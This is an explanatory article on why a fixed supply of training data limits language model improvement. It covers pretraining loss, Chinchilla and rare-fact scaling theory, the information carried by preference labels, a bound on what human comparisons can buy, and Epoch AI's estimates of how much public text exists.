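# Why fixed training data stops improving language models: pretraining text, fine-tuning sets and human feedback

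## How language models are trained, and three ways data can run out

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of a text, so it can write by choosing one piece after another. Developers train it in two phases. In pretraining, by far the longer phase, the network learns to predict text from web pages, books, papers and program code. In post-training, it learns to give useful answers from much smaller sets of example answers, human preferences and scored attempts. For some years, developers could reliably improve models by using larger networks and more text. Since about 2024, several prominent researchers have argued that this approach is nearing its limit, because the useful text is nearly used up and human feedback can improve a model only to a limited extent.

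A developer may have ten times last year's computing power but nearly the same text, because computing power can grow faster than people write new text. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists 173 billion tokens of new code from the code-hosting site GitHub among the data Nvidia released with the model. (A token is the unit of text a model reads and predicts, roughly three quarters of an English word.) That equals only 0.7 per cent of the 25 trillion tokens on which Nvidia pretrained a smaller model in the same family, according to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). The developer can use the extra computing power to train a bigger network on the old text, train on the text several times, have a model rewrite it, or do more post-training. Which of these is worthwhile depends on how much a model can still learn from the available data.

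### Pretraining and validation loss

The text for pretraining is a static corpus, which the developer fixes before training starts and which does not change in response to what the model has learned. Given a stretch of this text, such as "The cat sat on the", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable in that context. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) classes this as self-supervised learning because the supervision comes from the text itself. Pretraining can be so large because human annotators don't have to label the text.

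The error on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Averaged over N tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

Developers compute this average on text kept out of training and call it the validation loss; lower is better. The held-out text matters for the developer with the old corpus because a network trained for many epochs, or full passes, over the same documents can start to memorise them. Its error on those documents then keeps falling while its error on unseen text stalls or gets worse.

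Recent language models have been trained on trillions of tokens. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a small bilingual model trained on 2.8 trillion. In *Olmo 3* (2025), Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues used up to 5.9 trillion, then 100 billion more of selected material and another 50 to 100 billion for training on long documents. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reports 32 and 33 trillion for its two models. The research institute Epoch AI has estimated the stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens. The training figures may count some text more than once, because a data mix may repeat parts of the pool it is drawn from, as Ettinger and colleagues note.

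### One prompt through post-training

A base model, the network that pretraining produces, only continues text. Given the prompt "How can I tell whether an egg is still fresh?", it may well produce four more kitchen questions, since web pages are full of such lists. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to answer instead. Someone writes a good answer, such as "Put the egg in water; if it floats, it is old", and the model trains on the prompt and answer together. It still learns by predicting the next token, but only the answer counts towards the loss. The developers of Index SLM, for example, mask every token outside the response.

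Next the developer samples two answers to the egg question from the fine-tuned model. One describes the water test in two sentences, and the other takes a page to explain why old eggs float. A rater marks the answer she prefers. This mark is called a preference comparison. It holds at most one bit of information, but it takes little work to collect, and a rater can often judge an answer she could not have written herself.

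From many such marks the developer trains a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score r. The usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

so that equal scores mean even odds and a gap of one point means 73 per cent for the higher score. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

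In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) proper, the model writes a new answer about the egg, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm changes the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. This loop repeats many thousands of times, with the reward model standing in for the rater on answers she never saw. A high score may mean very little for answers far from those that people compared, so developers commonly limit how far training may move the model's answers from those of its starting point. This limit is called a KL budget, after Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a shortcut that, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons.

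A checkable reward needs no rater. If the prompt is "What is 17 × 23?", a program compares the answer with 391. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), which describes an American model, states a preference for such rewards wherever an objective check exists, with a learned reward model used otherwise. The egg question would need the reward model. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, described the procedure to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. The model may take thousands of steps towards a solution, a grader scores only the finished solution, and that score becomes the training signal for every step. The developer has to supply problems and a test, but no example answers. The answer 391 also stays correct however much the model's method changes, whereas a reward model's scores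 may become unreliable.

Fine-tuning and human feedback use far less data than pretraining. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), in an appendix on training, puts the range for fine-tuning at thousands to millions of labelled examples. The Index SLM developers collected more than ten million question-and-answer pairs, filtered them heavily, added some targeted examples, and ended with fewer than 100,000. If each example averaged a thousand tokens, their pretraining text was about 28,000 times larger. For reward models, *From Tokens To Agents* mentions thousands of ranked comparisons, but sets can be much bigger. Tables in *OLMo-Detect* (2026) show between 367,000 and 378,000 prompts in the preference stage of OLMo 2, an earlier open model, depending on the model's size. These figures count prompts, regardless of whether people or models judged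 the answers. The gap in computing time is smaller. The larger Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 47 days of pretraining and 9 days of post-training.

### Three different claims

"We are running out of data" can mean at least three things, and people tend to say them in one breath.

The claim that data is running out may be about supply, meaning that developers have used, or soon will have used, the text that exists. Researchers can test this by counting unique tokens and comparing the count with the growth of training runs. The claim fits pretraining much better than post-training, because a developer can always pay for more comparisons of model responses. Nvidia still does this; *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes an RLHF stage that adds newly collected preference data to a blend much like the previous one.

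Saying that data has run out may instead mean that its marginal value has fallen, so that the next batch improves a model less than the last one did. How much a batch helps depends on which data is added and how improvement is measured. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports an experiment in which adding a few synthetic legal datasets to a small model's pretraining raised its average on a stand-in for a legal benchmark from 64.6 to 74.7. That is a large gain, but the developers made the data for exactly that kind of test, so the result does not show that the model became better at anything else.

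Or the claim may be about a ceiling, a level that the model can't exceed however long it trains on the data. Human labels raise this concern because they are noisy and become outdated. Raters who see the same two answers about the egg often disagree. Last year's comparisons rank last year's answers, and if the current model no longer writes anything like those answers, the comparisons don't directly show which of its new answers is better. On-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the model being trained, avoid this second problem. Random errors average out over many labels, but tastes that the raters share would remain even after the same people supplied another hundred thousand. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists a narrow population of labellers among the limitations of an early and influential RLHF experiment.

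Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others, and can even count against them. Running out of good text is a serious problem if the last trillion tokens helped as much as the trillion before, but it hardly matters if additional text stopped helping long ago. Olmo 3 is a useful case because its team left some text unused. The cleaned pool held 9 trillion tokens and the training mix about 6 trillion, including extra copies of the better documents, so at least 3 trillion tokens in the pool were never used for training. Limited computing power explains some of that, but the team evidently thought repeating good text was more useful than adding some of the rest.

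Falling marginal value does not imply a ceiling either. Suppose that every tenfold increase in data removes a fifth of a model's remaining errors, so that 100 errors fall to 80, then 64, then 51. Each step takes ten times as much data as the one before, and someone who looked only at the last two points might well report a plateau, but errors would keep falling as long as the developer could keep adding data at that rate. A ceiling also does not imply a shortage. A developer can have a million comparisons and find that the model has stopped improving because of who made them, or because they are old. If they are old, a modest number of new ones may be enough for the model to improve again.

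### Who has made the argument, and in what words

The best-known warning about limited training data came from Ilya Sutskever on 13 December 2024, when he accepted an award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for a paper he had co-written ten years earlier. He predicted the end of the method that had made his name: "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," as Dastin (2024) reported for Reuters in *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*. Computing power was growing, he said, but "the data is not growing, because we have but one internet". He spoke of "peak data" and compared training data to fossil fuel. The news site The Decoder objected that data, unlike oil, is not used up, and interpreted the shortage as one of knowledge that a model can still extract. That claim is different from the claim that there is only one internet, and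 harder to establish. The ways forward Sutskever named were AI agents, synthetic data and more computation when a model answers.

He was a little more guarded a year later. He told Patel that the data is "very clearly finite", but also that, judging from posts on Twitter, Google's Gemini team appeared to have found a way to get more out of pretraining. He thought a hundredfold increase in scale would certainly make a difference but doubted that it would transform everything. He is well placed to judge how much further scaling would help, but these are opinions, and he gave no measurements to support them.

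In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading figures in reinforcement learning, make a broader case that includes all three claims. They write that the sources of high-quality data "have either already been, or soon will be consumed". They define high-quality data as data that can still improve a strong model, so the supply shrinks whenever models get better, even if no pages are deleted. They also call progress from supervised learning on human data "demonstrably slowing", but give no figure or citation in that sentence.

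The argument for a ceiling in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" is much more developed. Raters can judge an output without seeing its consequences, as when someone approves a cake recipe without tasting the cake. The paper argues that rewards based on such "human prejudgement" usually impose an "impenetrable ceiling", because the model cannot discover a strategy that the rater fails to appreciate. It also argues that any static procedure for generating synthetic data will soon fall behind the model. It therefore calls for rewards based on consequences and for data that improve as the model does. Its main example is AlphaProof, a system for mathematical proof that started from about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. AlphaProof is a good example of what a checkable reward can do, but it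 is much less clear how far the lesson applies to questions without a proof checker. For those, the paper only proposes rewards, such as heart rates for fitness advice and exam results for language teaching.

Elon Musk said on a livestream that AI training had "exhausted basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge". TRT World reported his remark alongside a warning from Andrew Duncan of the Alan Turing Institute about diminishing returns from synthetic text. Duncan's warning concerns how much additional synthetic data helps, rather than the supply of human data that Musk described.

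Several kinds of evidence help show how data runs out. Researchers can derive from theory how much a network could learn from a fixed number of tokens, but only under assumptions about the text and the network that may not hold. Counts of the world's text measure only supply. The best evidence on the marginal value of data comes from controlled training runs, in which researchers vary the amount of data or the number of epochs and hold the rest constant, though usually on models much smaller than the ones people use. Studies in which several people judge the same answers indicate the most a model could learn from human labels. The record of deployed models is the only evidence at full scale, but it has no controls. Each new release differs from the last in data, size and method at once, so a jump or a stall in its scores does not by itself show what the data contributed.

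## Theory: how much a fixed dataset can teach

A developer with ten times last year's computing power but the same text needs to know how much further the loss can fall. Researchers usually estimate this with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trains on. They fit the formula to many small training runs, then use it to predict the loss of a larger one.

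### The Chinchilla law with the text held fixed

The standard scaling law is the Chinchilla law, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022 and which takes its name from one of their models:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here N is the number of parameters (the network's adjustable weights), D is the number of training tokens, and the other five symbols are constants that researchers estimate from their runs. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) explains each term. E is the lowest loss any model can reach, because people do not write predictably enough for anyone to be sure of the next word. After "The cat sat on the", the next word may be "mat" or "sofa", and more training text cannot settle which. A/N^α is the loss added by a network too small to represent all the patterns in language, and B/D^β is the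 loss added by training on too little text. These two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, respectively.

Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so extra computing power can go into a larger network (N) or more text (D). If D cannot grow, all of it has to go into N, which does not affect the B/D^β term. However large the network becomes, the loss only approaches E + B/D^β.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, estimated the constants from models of 14 million to 600 million parameters, trained on 30 million to 30 billion fresh tokens. They found E = 1.35, A = 205, α = 0.283, B = 16,597 and β = 0.435.

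| Fresh tokens (D) | Data term B/D^β | Removed by the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 3.41 | |
| 3 billion | 1.25 | 2.16 |
| 30 billion | 0.46 | 0.79 |

Each tenfold increase in training data multiplies the term by 10^−0.435, or 0.37, so each increase removes the same share of what remains but a smaller amount than the one before. Because the loss is a negative logarithm of probability, the term can be converted into a ratio of probabilities. After training on 3 billion tokens, even an enormous network would give the correct next token a probability about 3.5 times lower, on a geometric average, than it would after training on unlimited text. At 30 billion tokens, the factor is 1.6.

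Suppose a developer has 3 billion tokens of text and a network of 600 million parameters. Under the formula, the network's loss is 1.35 + 0.67 + 1.25 = 3.27. With the same text, a network ten times larger would reach 2.95, one a hundred times larger would reach 2.78, and no network would get below 2.60. The original network would reach 2.48 if it had ten times the text. With these constants, at least a developer who starts with so little text would gain more from a tenfold increase in text than from an unlimited increase in parameters.

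The formula's constants come from small runs. At 3 trillion tokens, slightly more than the small Index SLM model trained on, the formula gives a data term of 0.06. The fit's typical error on one-pass runs is about 4 per cent of the loss, or roughly 0.1 for a model with a loss of 3. That error is larger than the data term, so an extrapolation that far is little more than a guess. The floor, E, is also uncertain because it is inferred from where the fitted curve would flatten out. Qin and colleagues give it a 95 per cent interval of 1.0 to 1.6. The interval for β, which governs how quickly returns diminish, is tighter, from 0.40 to 0.47.

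The law also assumes that every training token is unique, as Lovelace and colleagues point out. A developer who repeats or rewrites the old text has more tokens to train on but no more fresh ones, and the formula has no symbol for the difference. (Qin and colleagues extend it by counting each repeated or rewritten token as a fraction of a fresh one.)

The Chinchilla law supports the claim that the marginal value of data falls, and it implies a limit on how much a model can improve when its training text is fixed. It gives no reason to expect a plateau while fresh text keeps coming, because more text always shrinks the data term (the part of the loss due to limited data) without bringing it to zero. Each halving of that term takes about five times as much text.

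### Why rare facts produce this curve

The Chinchilla law is fitted to observations and does not explain why loss should fall as a power of the amount of data. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) looked for the simplest learner that would behave this way and arrived at one that only memorises. It stores every labelled item it sees, such as a word with its grammatical class, and recalls the label when the item appears again. It makes errors only on items it has never seen.

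If item i comes up with probability θᵢ, the chance of an error after n examples is

Σ θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)ⁿ,

since an error requires that the item was absent from the first n examples and then appears in the next one. What this sum does as n grows depends entirely on how common the items are. With ten equally common items it is 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 1 per cent within fifty examples. That is exponential decay, and a developer whose data behaved like this would soon be finished. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) gives the same formula for equally common items, and it too obtains a power law once some items are much rarer than others.

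In an English text, the most frequent word comes up about twice as often as the second and three times as often as the third, a pattern named after the linguist George Zipf. As a simple example of such uneven frequencies, consider an endless list of facts in which fact k comes up with probability 1/(k(k + 1)). The first fact comes up half the time, the second a sixth of the time, the tenth once in 110 cases, and the hundredth about once in 10,000. After 100 examples, a learner that memorises the facts it sees has seen about 17 different ones and gets 8.9 per cent of new cases wrong. After 1,000 examples it has seen about 55 and gets 2.8 per cent wrong, and after 10,000 it has seen about 176 and gets 0.9 per cent wrong.

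Every tenfold increase in data divides the error by the square root of ten. This is because after n examples, the remaining errors come mostly from facts with a probability near 1/n. The learner already knows the more common facts, and the much rarer ones hardly ever come up. Of the 9,000 examples between the thousandth and the ten-thousandth, only about 120 contained a fact the learner didn't already know.

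Hutter showed that, in general, if the frequency of the kth fact is proportional to k^−(1+α), the error falls as n^−β, with β = α/(1 + α). In the example, α is 1 and β is one half. He checked the rule on the first 20,469 words of a book from a standard test collection. More than half of the distinct words in this excerpt occur only once. A power law described the learning curve fairly well, but the error eventually fell faster than predicted because a file has only finitely many different words.

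Hutter also argues that the world's supply of facts is effectively endless. A model with a fixed number of unknowns, given more data than it has unknowns, improves with an exponent of one half or one, depending on how one measures error. Language models improve more slowly; Qin and colleagues, for example, found an exponent of 0.435. Hutter conjectures that only data of unbounded complexity can produce these smaller exponents. If he is right, text will always contain things a model doesn't know, but they will become rarer, and the developer will have to pay for more and more repetition to reach each one.

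Hutter calls his learner "totally unrealistic" as a model of deep learning, though he believes it captures a true reason for the observed curves. It cannot generalise, so knowing that cats and dogs are animals does not help it with foxes. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) give a slightly more realistic account in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that what a model learns comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum may be a fact, or a skill such as adding two numbers, which covers cases the model has never seen. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first.

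Their derivation assumes that the kth quantum helps with a fraction pₖ of the text, where pₖ is proportional to k^−(1+α), and that the network needs τ examples of a quantum to learn it. A dataset of D examples contains about Dpₖ examples of quantum k, so the network can learn quanta up to the k at which Dpₖ = τ. Solving for k shows that the number of quanta learned grows as D^(1/(1+α)). The remaining loss is the combined frequency of the quanta not yet learned, and it falls as D^(−α/(1+α)), the exponent Hutter found.

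The number of quanta learned grows much faster than the loss falls. Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with 500 separate puzzles whose frequencies followed such a law with α = 0.4. At that value, a network trained on ten times as much data learns about five times as many quanta, while its reducible loss only about halves. In their experiments, the loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped, at a different point for each puzzle, and the smooth overall curve was an average of these drops. A small fall in validation loss can therefore mean that a network has learned many new skills, each seldom needed. Whether they matter depends on the user, and they may matter a lot to somebody asking about an obscure disease.

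The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues examined the Pythia series of open models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, on about 10 million tokens of held-out text. On some tokens the loss fell abruptly at a particular model size, but on most it improved at several sizes, as if many quanta contributed to each prediction. Their theory also implies that the exponent for data should equal α/(1 + α), where α is the exponent for model size. With the α of 0.283 given above, the data exponent should be 0.22, but Qin and colleagues measured 0.435. Even the top of their interval for α gives only 0.27. So at least one of the theory's simplifying assumptions (that every quantum takes up the same amount of the network, for instance) fails for those models.

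Other theorists have changed the assumptions. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power-law distribution of subtasks instead of assuming it, and suggests that networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) considers data from an artificial grammar with several hidden levels. A learner can infer a rule once the rule's statistical traces stand out in the data, and once it has worked out one level, it can reconstruct the rest. When all rules are equally common, the learning curve is S-shaped, with error hardly changing until the dataset reaches a certain size and then dropping quickly. Real text surely contains both grammar and trivia. The rare-facts account probably describes the trivia better, and trivia are what models still have left to learn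 after trillions of tokens.

### What a second pass can add

If the developer trains on the old text twice, the second pass provides no new information, so a learner that had extracted everything on the first pass would gain nothing from it. Hutter's memorising learner, for example, would still have 176 facts stored after seeing the same 10,000 examples again.

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of text, and one adjustment is seldom enough to learn a fact. Suppose a network needs about twenty exposures to a fact to learn it, and the corpus mentions it in five documents. The network will not have learned the fact after one pass through the corpus, but it may have after four. More passes will not teach it a fact that the corpus never mentions, unless it can infer that fact from others.

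Michaud and colleagues separate these two bottlenecks. When a network trains for many epochs on a small set, the limit is the information in the set, which has too few examples of rare quanta for the network to learn them. In a single pass over a large set, the limit may instead be the speed of gradient descent, since a rare quantum takes proportionally more steps to learn. In their model both limits produce the same exponent. Researchers fit the Chinchilla law to single-pass runs, where ten times the text also means ten times as many training steps at a fixed batch size. Because the exponents match, they cannot tell from the slope of the curve whether the extra text or the extra training lowered the loss. Some of the data term may therefore be undertraining, which more passes could remove. The 1.25 that seemed fixed for the developer with 3 billion tokens applies to a single pass over that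 text, and would probably be lower with repeated passes.

How much lower depends partly on how much the network can store. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 had about 3 bits of capacity for each token of its training text, assuming a trillion parameters and ten trillion tokens. The essay suggests that the network's size therefore roughly matched how much there was to learn from the text. But its estimate counts every bit of computer memory that holds the weights. In experiments cited in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), networks stored only about 2 bits per parameter after very long training. At that rate, GPT-4 would have had room for a fifth of a bit per token, and could hardly have stored everything there was to learn from even one pass through the text. A large network trained on a small corpus, by contrast, has plenty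 of room and may fill it by memorising particular documents.

Theory therefore sets only loose limits on the value of repeating data. A second pass cannot be worth much more, if any more, than the same amount of new text from the same source, and the value of further passes must eventually fall to zero or become negative. Experiments have to determine how soon that happens.

### How many bits a label holds

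In post-training, the developer can buy new data, but each item carries little information. A preference comparison between two responses carries at most one bit, which is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

It usually carries less, because raters make mistakes. Suppose that each of two answers is equally likely to be the better one and that the rater picks correctly with probability q. The information in her label is then

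1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

A label from a rater who is always right supplies one bit of information. This falls to 0.28 bit if the rater is right 80 per cent of the time, 0.03 bit at 60 per cent, and zero if the rater guesses. It therefore takes more than thirty labels at 60 per cent accuracy to match one perfect label.

Labels also lose value as the reward model improves. If the model predicts a rater's choice with 90 per cent confidence, and that confidence is justified, even a perfect label carries less than half a bit of information on average, because it usually just confirms the prediction. A million comparisons of clearly good answers with clearly bad ones would be easy to collect, but those after the first few thousand would add very little information.

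The developer's choice of pairs also matters. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) identifies two factors that govern how quickly a reward model learns from comparisons. The first is the margin, which is how lopsided the true preferences are. When two answers are nearly tied, the label is nearly random. The second is how well the comparisons connect the answers to each other. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so if raters compare polite answers only with polite ones and blunt answers only with blunt ones, the labels alone don't determine whether politeness is better.

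Pukdee and colleagues also show that learning from preferences can have a limit that no number of labels removes. The standard formula for preferences gives every answer a single score. If most raters prefer a short answer to a detailed one, the detailed one to a funny one, and the funny one to the short one, no three scores can reproduce those preferences. With more labels, the reward model converges to the closest set of preferences that scores can express. The limit comes from the formula, not the raters, so a developer could avoid it with a different kind of reward model.

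Text carries much more information by this measure. A page of 500 words has about 670 tokens, and the model has to predict each of them. In *LoRA Without Regret*, John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines put the typical loss at around one bit per token. The page therefore carries about 670 bits, as much as about 2,400 labels from the rater who is right 80 per cent of the time. The model would need to store at most that much to memorise the page. Much of that information, such as whether the writer chose "big" or "large", is of no use for anything else.

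Reinforcement learning with a checkable reward is at the other extreme. *bits per sample*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, points out that a model may write tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning before it receives a single score. Schulman's article derives a limit on the information each attempt can provide under policy-gradient methods, the family of algorithms commonly used for language models. Each update to the weights is the product of two factors. The first is the direction that would make the attempt more probable, which depends only on the model and what it wrote. The second, the advantage, is a number that measures how much better the attempt scored than expected. All the information in an update about what the developer is rewarding comes from the advantage, so if the advantage can take B different values, an attempt yields at most log₂ B bits, regardless of its length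 or the model's size. If every attempt fails, the advantage is always the same and the model learns nothing.

Schulman and his colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, that is only 320,000 bits, about as much information as 480 pages of text by the estimate above. They predicted that such training would need very little capacity and tested this with LoRA, a technique that freezes the model and trains a small add-on instead. The smallest add-on, with 3 million parameters, reached the same peak accuracy as training the entire network. This fits the argument but doesn't prove it. The add-on could hold far more than 320,000 bits, so the experiment could not show how many of them the model absorbed.

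*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that its writer labels as speculative, makes a good case that scores and comparisons are worth collecting. Reinforcement learning often improves a model on a task within a few hundred steps, and sometimes visibly within ten, which pretraining practically never does. The essay's explanation is that pretraining supplies far more bits of information, but nearly all of them are irrelevant to the task, whereas a score at the end of an attempt concerns only whether the attempt succeeded. As further evidence, the essay notes that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts tends to work less well than reinforcement learning, although fine-tuning gets a signal from every token.

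The same essay accepts that the bits are few. A handful of well-aimed bits can make a model reliable at a skill it nearly has, but they cannot teach it English. Counting bits helps explain why a label or a score cannot replace a page of text, but it is little use for predicting which of them will help a particular model more. For preference data, one can bound the improvement itself.

### A bound on what comparisons can buy

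*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies how much a model's answers can improve when the developer's only information about quality comes from M comparisons. The simplified setup has a large set of possible answers, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For any given prompt, each answer is suitable with probability p. Raters compare M pairs of answers, which are chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the prompt. The starting model picks suitable answers without regard to reward, so its average reward is μ. The trained model may use the comparisons but must stay within a KL budget of K.

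Their theorem is that the average gain over the starting model is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

with a natural logarithm. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit, so a developer with few comparisons gets nothing from a larger KL budget, and a developer with a tight budget gets nothing from more comparisons.

The data half of the proof limits the possible gain by counting the compared answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and on average at most 2pM of them suit the prompt. Choosing an answer that nobody compared brings no expected gain, because there is no evidence that it is better than average. The trained model can therefore do no better than someone who knows the exact reward of every compared answer that suits the prompt and picks the best.

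It remains to show that the best of many normal draws is not very far above the mean. Let Z be the amount by which the best compared answer exceeds μ, or zero if none does. For any positive number t, e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(R − μ)) over the suitable compared answers, where R is an answer's reward. Each term of that sum has an average of e^(t²σ²/2), so the average of e^(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM)e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms gives

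average of Z ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2,

and the value of t that makes the right-hand side smallest turns it into σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The KL half has the same form. A general inequality from information theory limits how far an average can shift when a distribution moves by K, and here it gives a gain of at most K/t + tσ²/2. Choosing the best t again yields σ√(2K).

With p = 1 and a KL budget large enough not to matter, the gain is at most 3.9σ from 1,000 comparisons, 4.5σ from 10,000, 4.9σ from 100,000 and 5.4σ from a million. A thousand times as many comparisons raise the bound by less than 40%. Raising it by another σ beyond the 5.4σ would take about 360 million comparisons.

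Returns therefore diminish much faster here than under the Chinchilla law, where ten times the data always removes 63 per cent of the data term. But this bound has no ceiling either, because the logarithm grows without limit. The bound also depends heavily on p. If only one compared answer in a hundred is relevant to a given prompt, the bound rises from 2.5σ at 1,000 comparisons to 4.5σ at a million, an increase of four fifths. When comparisons carry over poorly to other prompts, the first ones help less, but adding more keeps helping for longer.

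The proof doesn't use the labels. It assumes the trained model has perfect knowledge of every answer in the dataset, so the bound would be the same if raters gave exact scores instead of noisy verdicts. The gain is therefore limited by how many answers people have looked at, rather than by the bit counts discussed earlier. Excellent answers are so rare that most datasets won't contain one. As in the rare-facts account of pretraining, progress depends on encountering things that rarely appear.

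Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset that comes fairly close to the upper bound. They take about √(2M) answers, compare every pair once, and rank the answers by how often they win. The gain then approaches σ√(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))}), which for large M and K is within a factor of √2 of the upper bound. Noisy labels don't change this in the long run, because each answer takes part in many comparisons and the errors average out, but it takes more comparisons for the formula to become accurate. The result also suggests that the KL budget should grow at the same rate as log(pM). A smaller budget wastes the data, and a larger one risks overoptimisation, the decline in true quality that Leo Gao and colleagues measured in 2023.

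Aouad and colleagues then tested the shape of the curve on real language models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model replaced human raters and supplied the true, or "gold", rewards. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site, which made 300 pairs per prompt, or 300,000 comparisons in all. The researchers trained smaller reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then had each model choose the best of N answers to each of 128 new prompts, for N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward it reached at any N.

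With noiseless labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in that peak. For the smallest reward model, a line in M explained 57 per cent and a line in √M explained 80 per cent. With noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the line in √(log M) still explained 95 to 96 per cent.

These good fits make it hard to believe that gains grow in proportion to the data or even to its square root, at least in this setting. They are weaker evidence for the exact formula. A line in log M without the square root fitted the smallest model almost as well (99.0 per cent against 99.2), and slightly better with noisy labels. Each fit used ten reward models and left the line's height and slope free, so it tested how the gain grows, not whether it stays under the bound.

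The experiment also does not confirm the mechanism in the proof. In the theorem, a model gains by choosing answers that raters have compared, but the experiment used new test prompts, and nobody had compared any of the answers to them. The whole gain therefore came from the reward model's ability to generalise, which the theory represents only by the single number p. The dataset grew by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, and collecting more comparisons on the same prompts instead might produce a different curve.

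The assumption that rewards are independent and normally distributed is a simplification. Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold rewards for four test prompts and found all four distributions skewed towards low scores. That skew means fewer outstanding answers than a normal curve would have, so extra comparisons would help even less. Independence is harder to defend, since two answers that make the same point in different words will have similar rewards, and a comparison involving one gives information about the other. Using a reward model in place of people is also a limitation, because it always applies the same standard, while human raters have different tastes and change their minds. The noisy-label runs therefore imitate human error but not human disagreement.

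The fixed starting model is the most important restriction for the question of whether feedback data runs out. Both the theorem and the experiment measure improvement over a model whose answers never change, with comparisons chosen in advance. A developer can instead train the model, sample new answers from the improved version and have people compare those. An answer that was rare and excellent in the first round may be ordinary in the second, and σ and μ then describe a new distribution. The bound still applies within each round, but it does not limit the total improvement over many rounds. Aouad and colleagues leave comparisons collected in this adaptive way to future work.

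## Estimates of how much text exists and when training will use it up

A scaling law takes the number of fresh tokens as given. The usual estimate of how many exist comes from Epoch AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimated the stock of public human-written text and the year in which a single training run would use all of it. Epoch AI rebuilt the estimate in June 2024 and found a much larger stock and a later date.

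### From web pages to 300 trillion tokens

Villalobos and colleagues first estimated how many pages Google's index contains. They picked 100 words ranging from common to rare and compared the number of Google results for each with how often it occurs in a large sample of web text. If one page in a thousand contains a word and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index should have about 250 billion pages. Their median estimate was also about 250 billion, but the estimates varied widely from word to word, and the 95 per cent interval runs from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Google's ordinary results page also shows about half as many results as the programming interface they used, so using that page instead would roughly halve the estimate.

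An average page in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. So the indexed web contains

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens.

Villalobos and colleagues report a median of 510 trillion tokens. This differs from the product of the central values because they drew each input from a range, and the ranges are lopsided (a token may take 2 to 5 bytes). Their 95 per cent interval for this raw total is 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

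Much of that text is of little use for training. In one experiment they relied on, researchers had already filtered Common Crawl down to a fifth of its size, and the best model still came from using only half of what was left. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that developers could use between 10 and 40 per cent of web text, after removing duplicates, without losing much performance. They then adjusted upwards, because a developer can train on the same text for several epochs. The multiplier is between 2 and 5, according to the summary that Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) published with the revision. With the geometric middle of each range, the estimate becomes

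510 trillion × 0.2 × 3.2 ≈ 326 trillion tokens.

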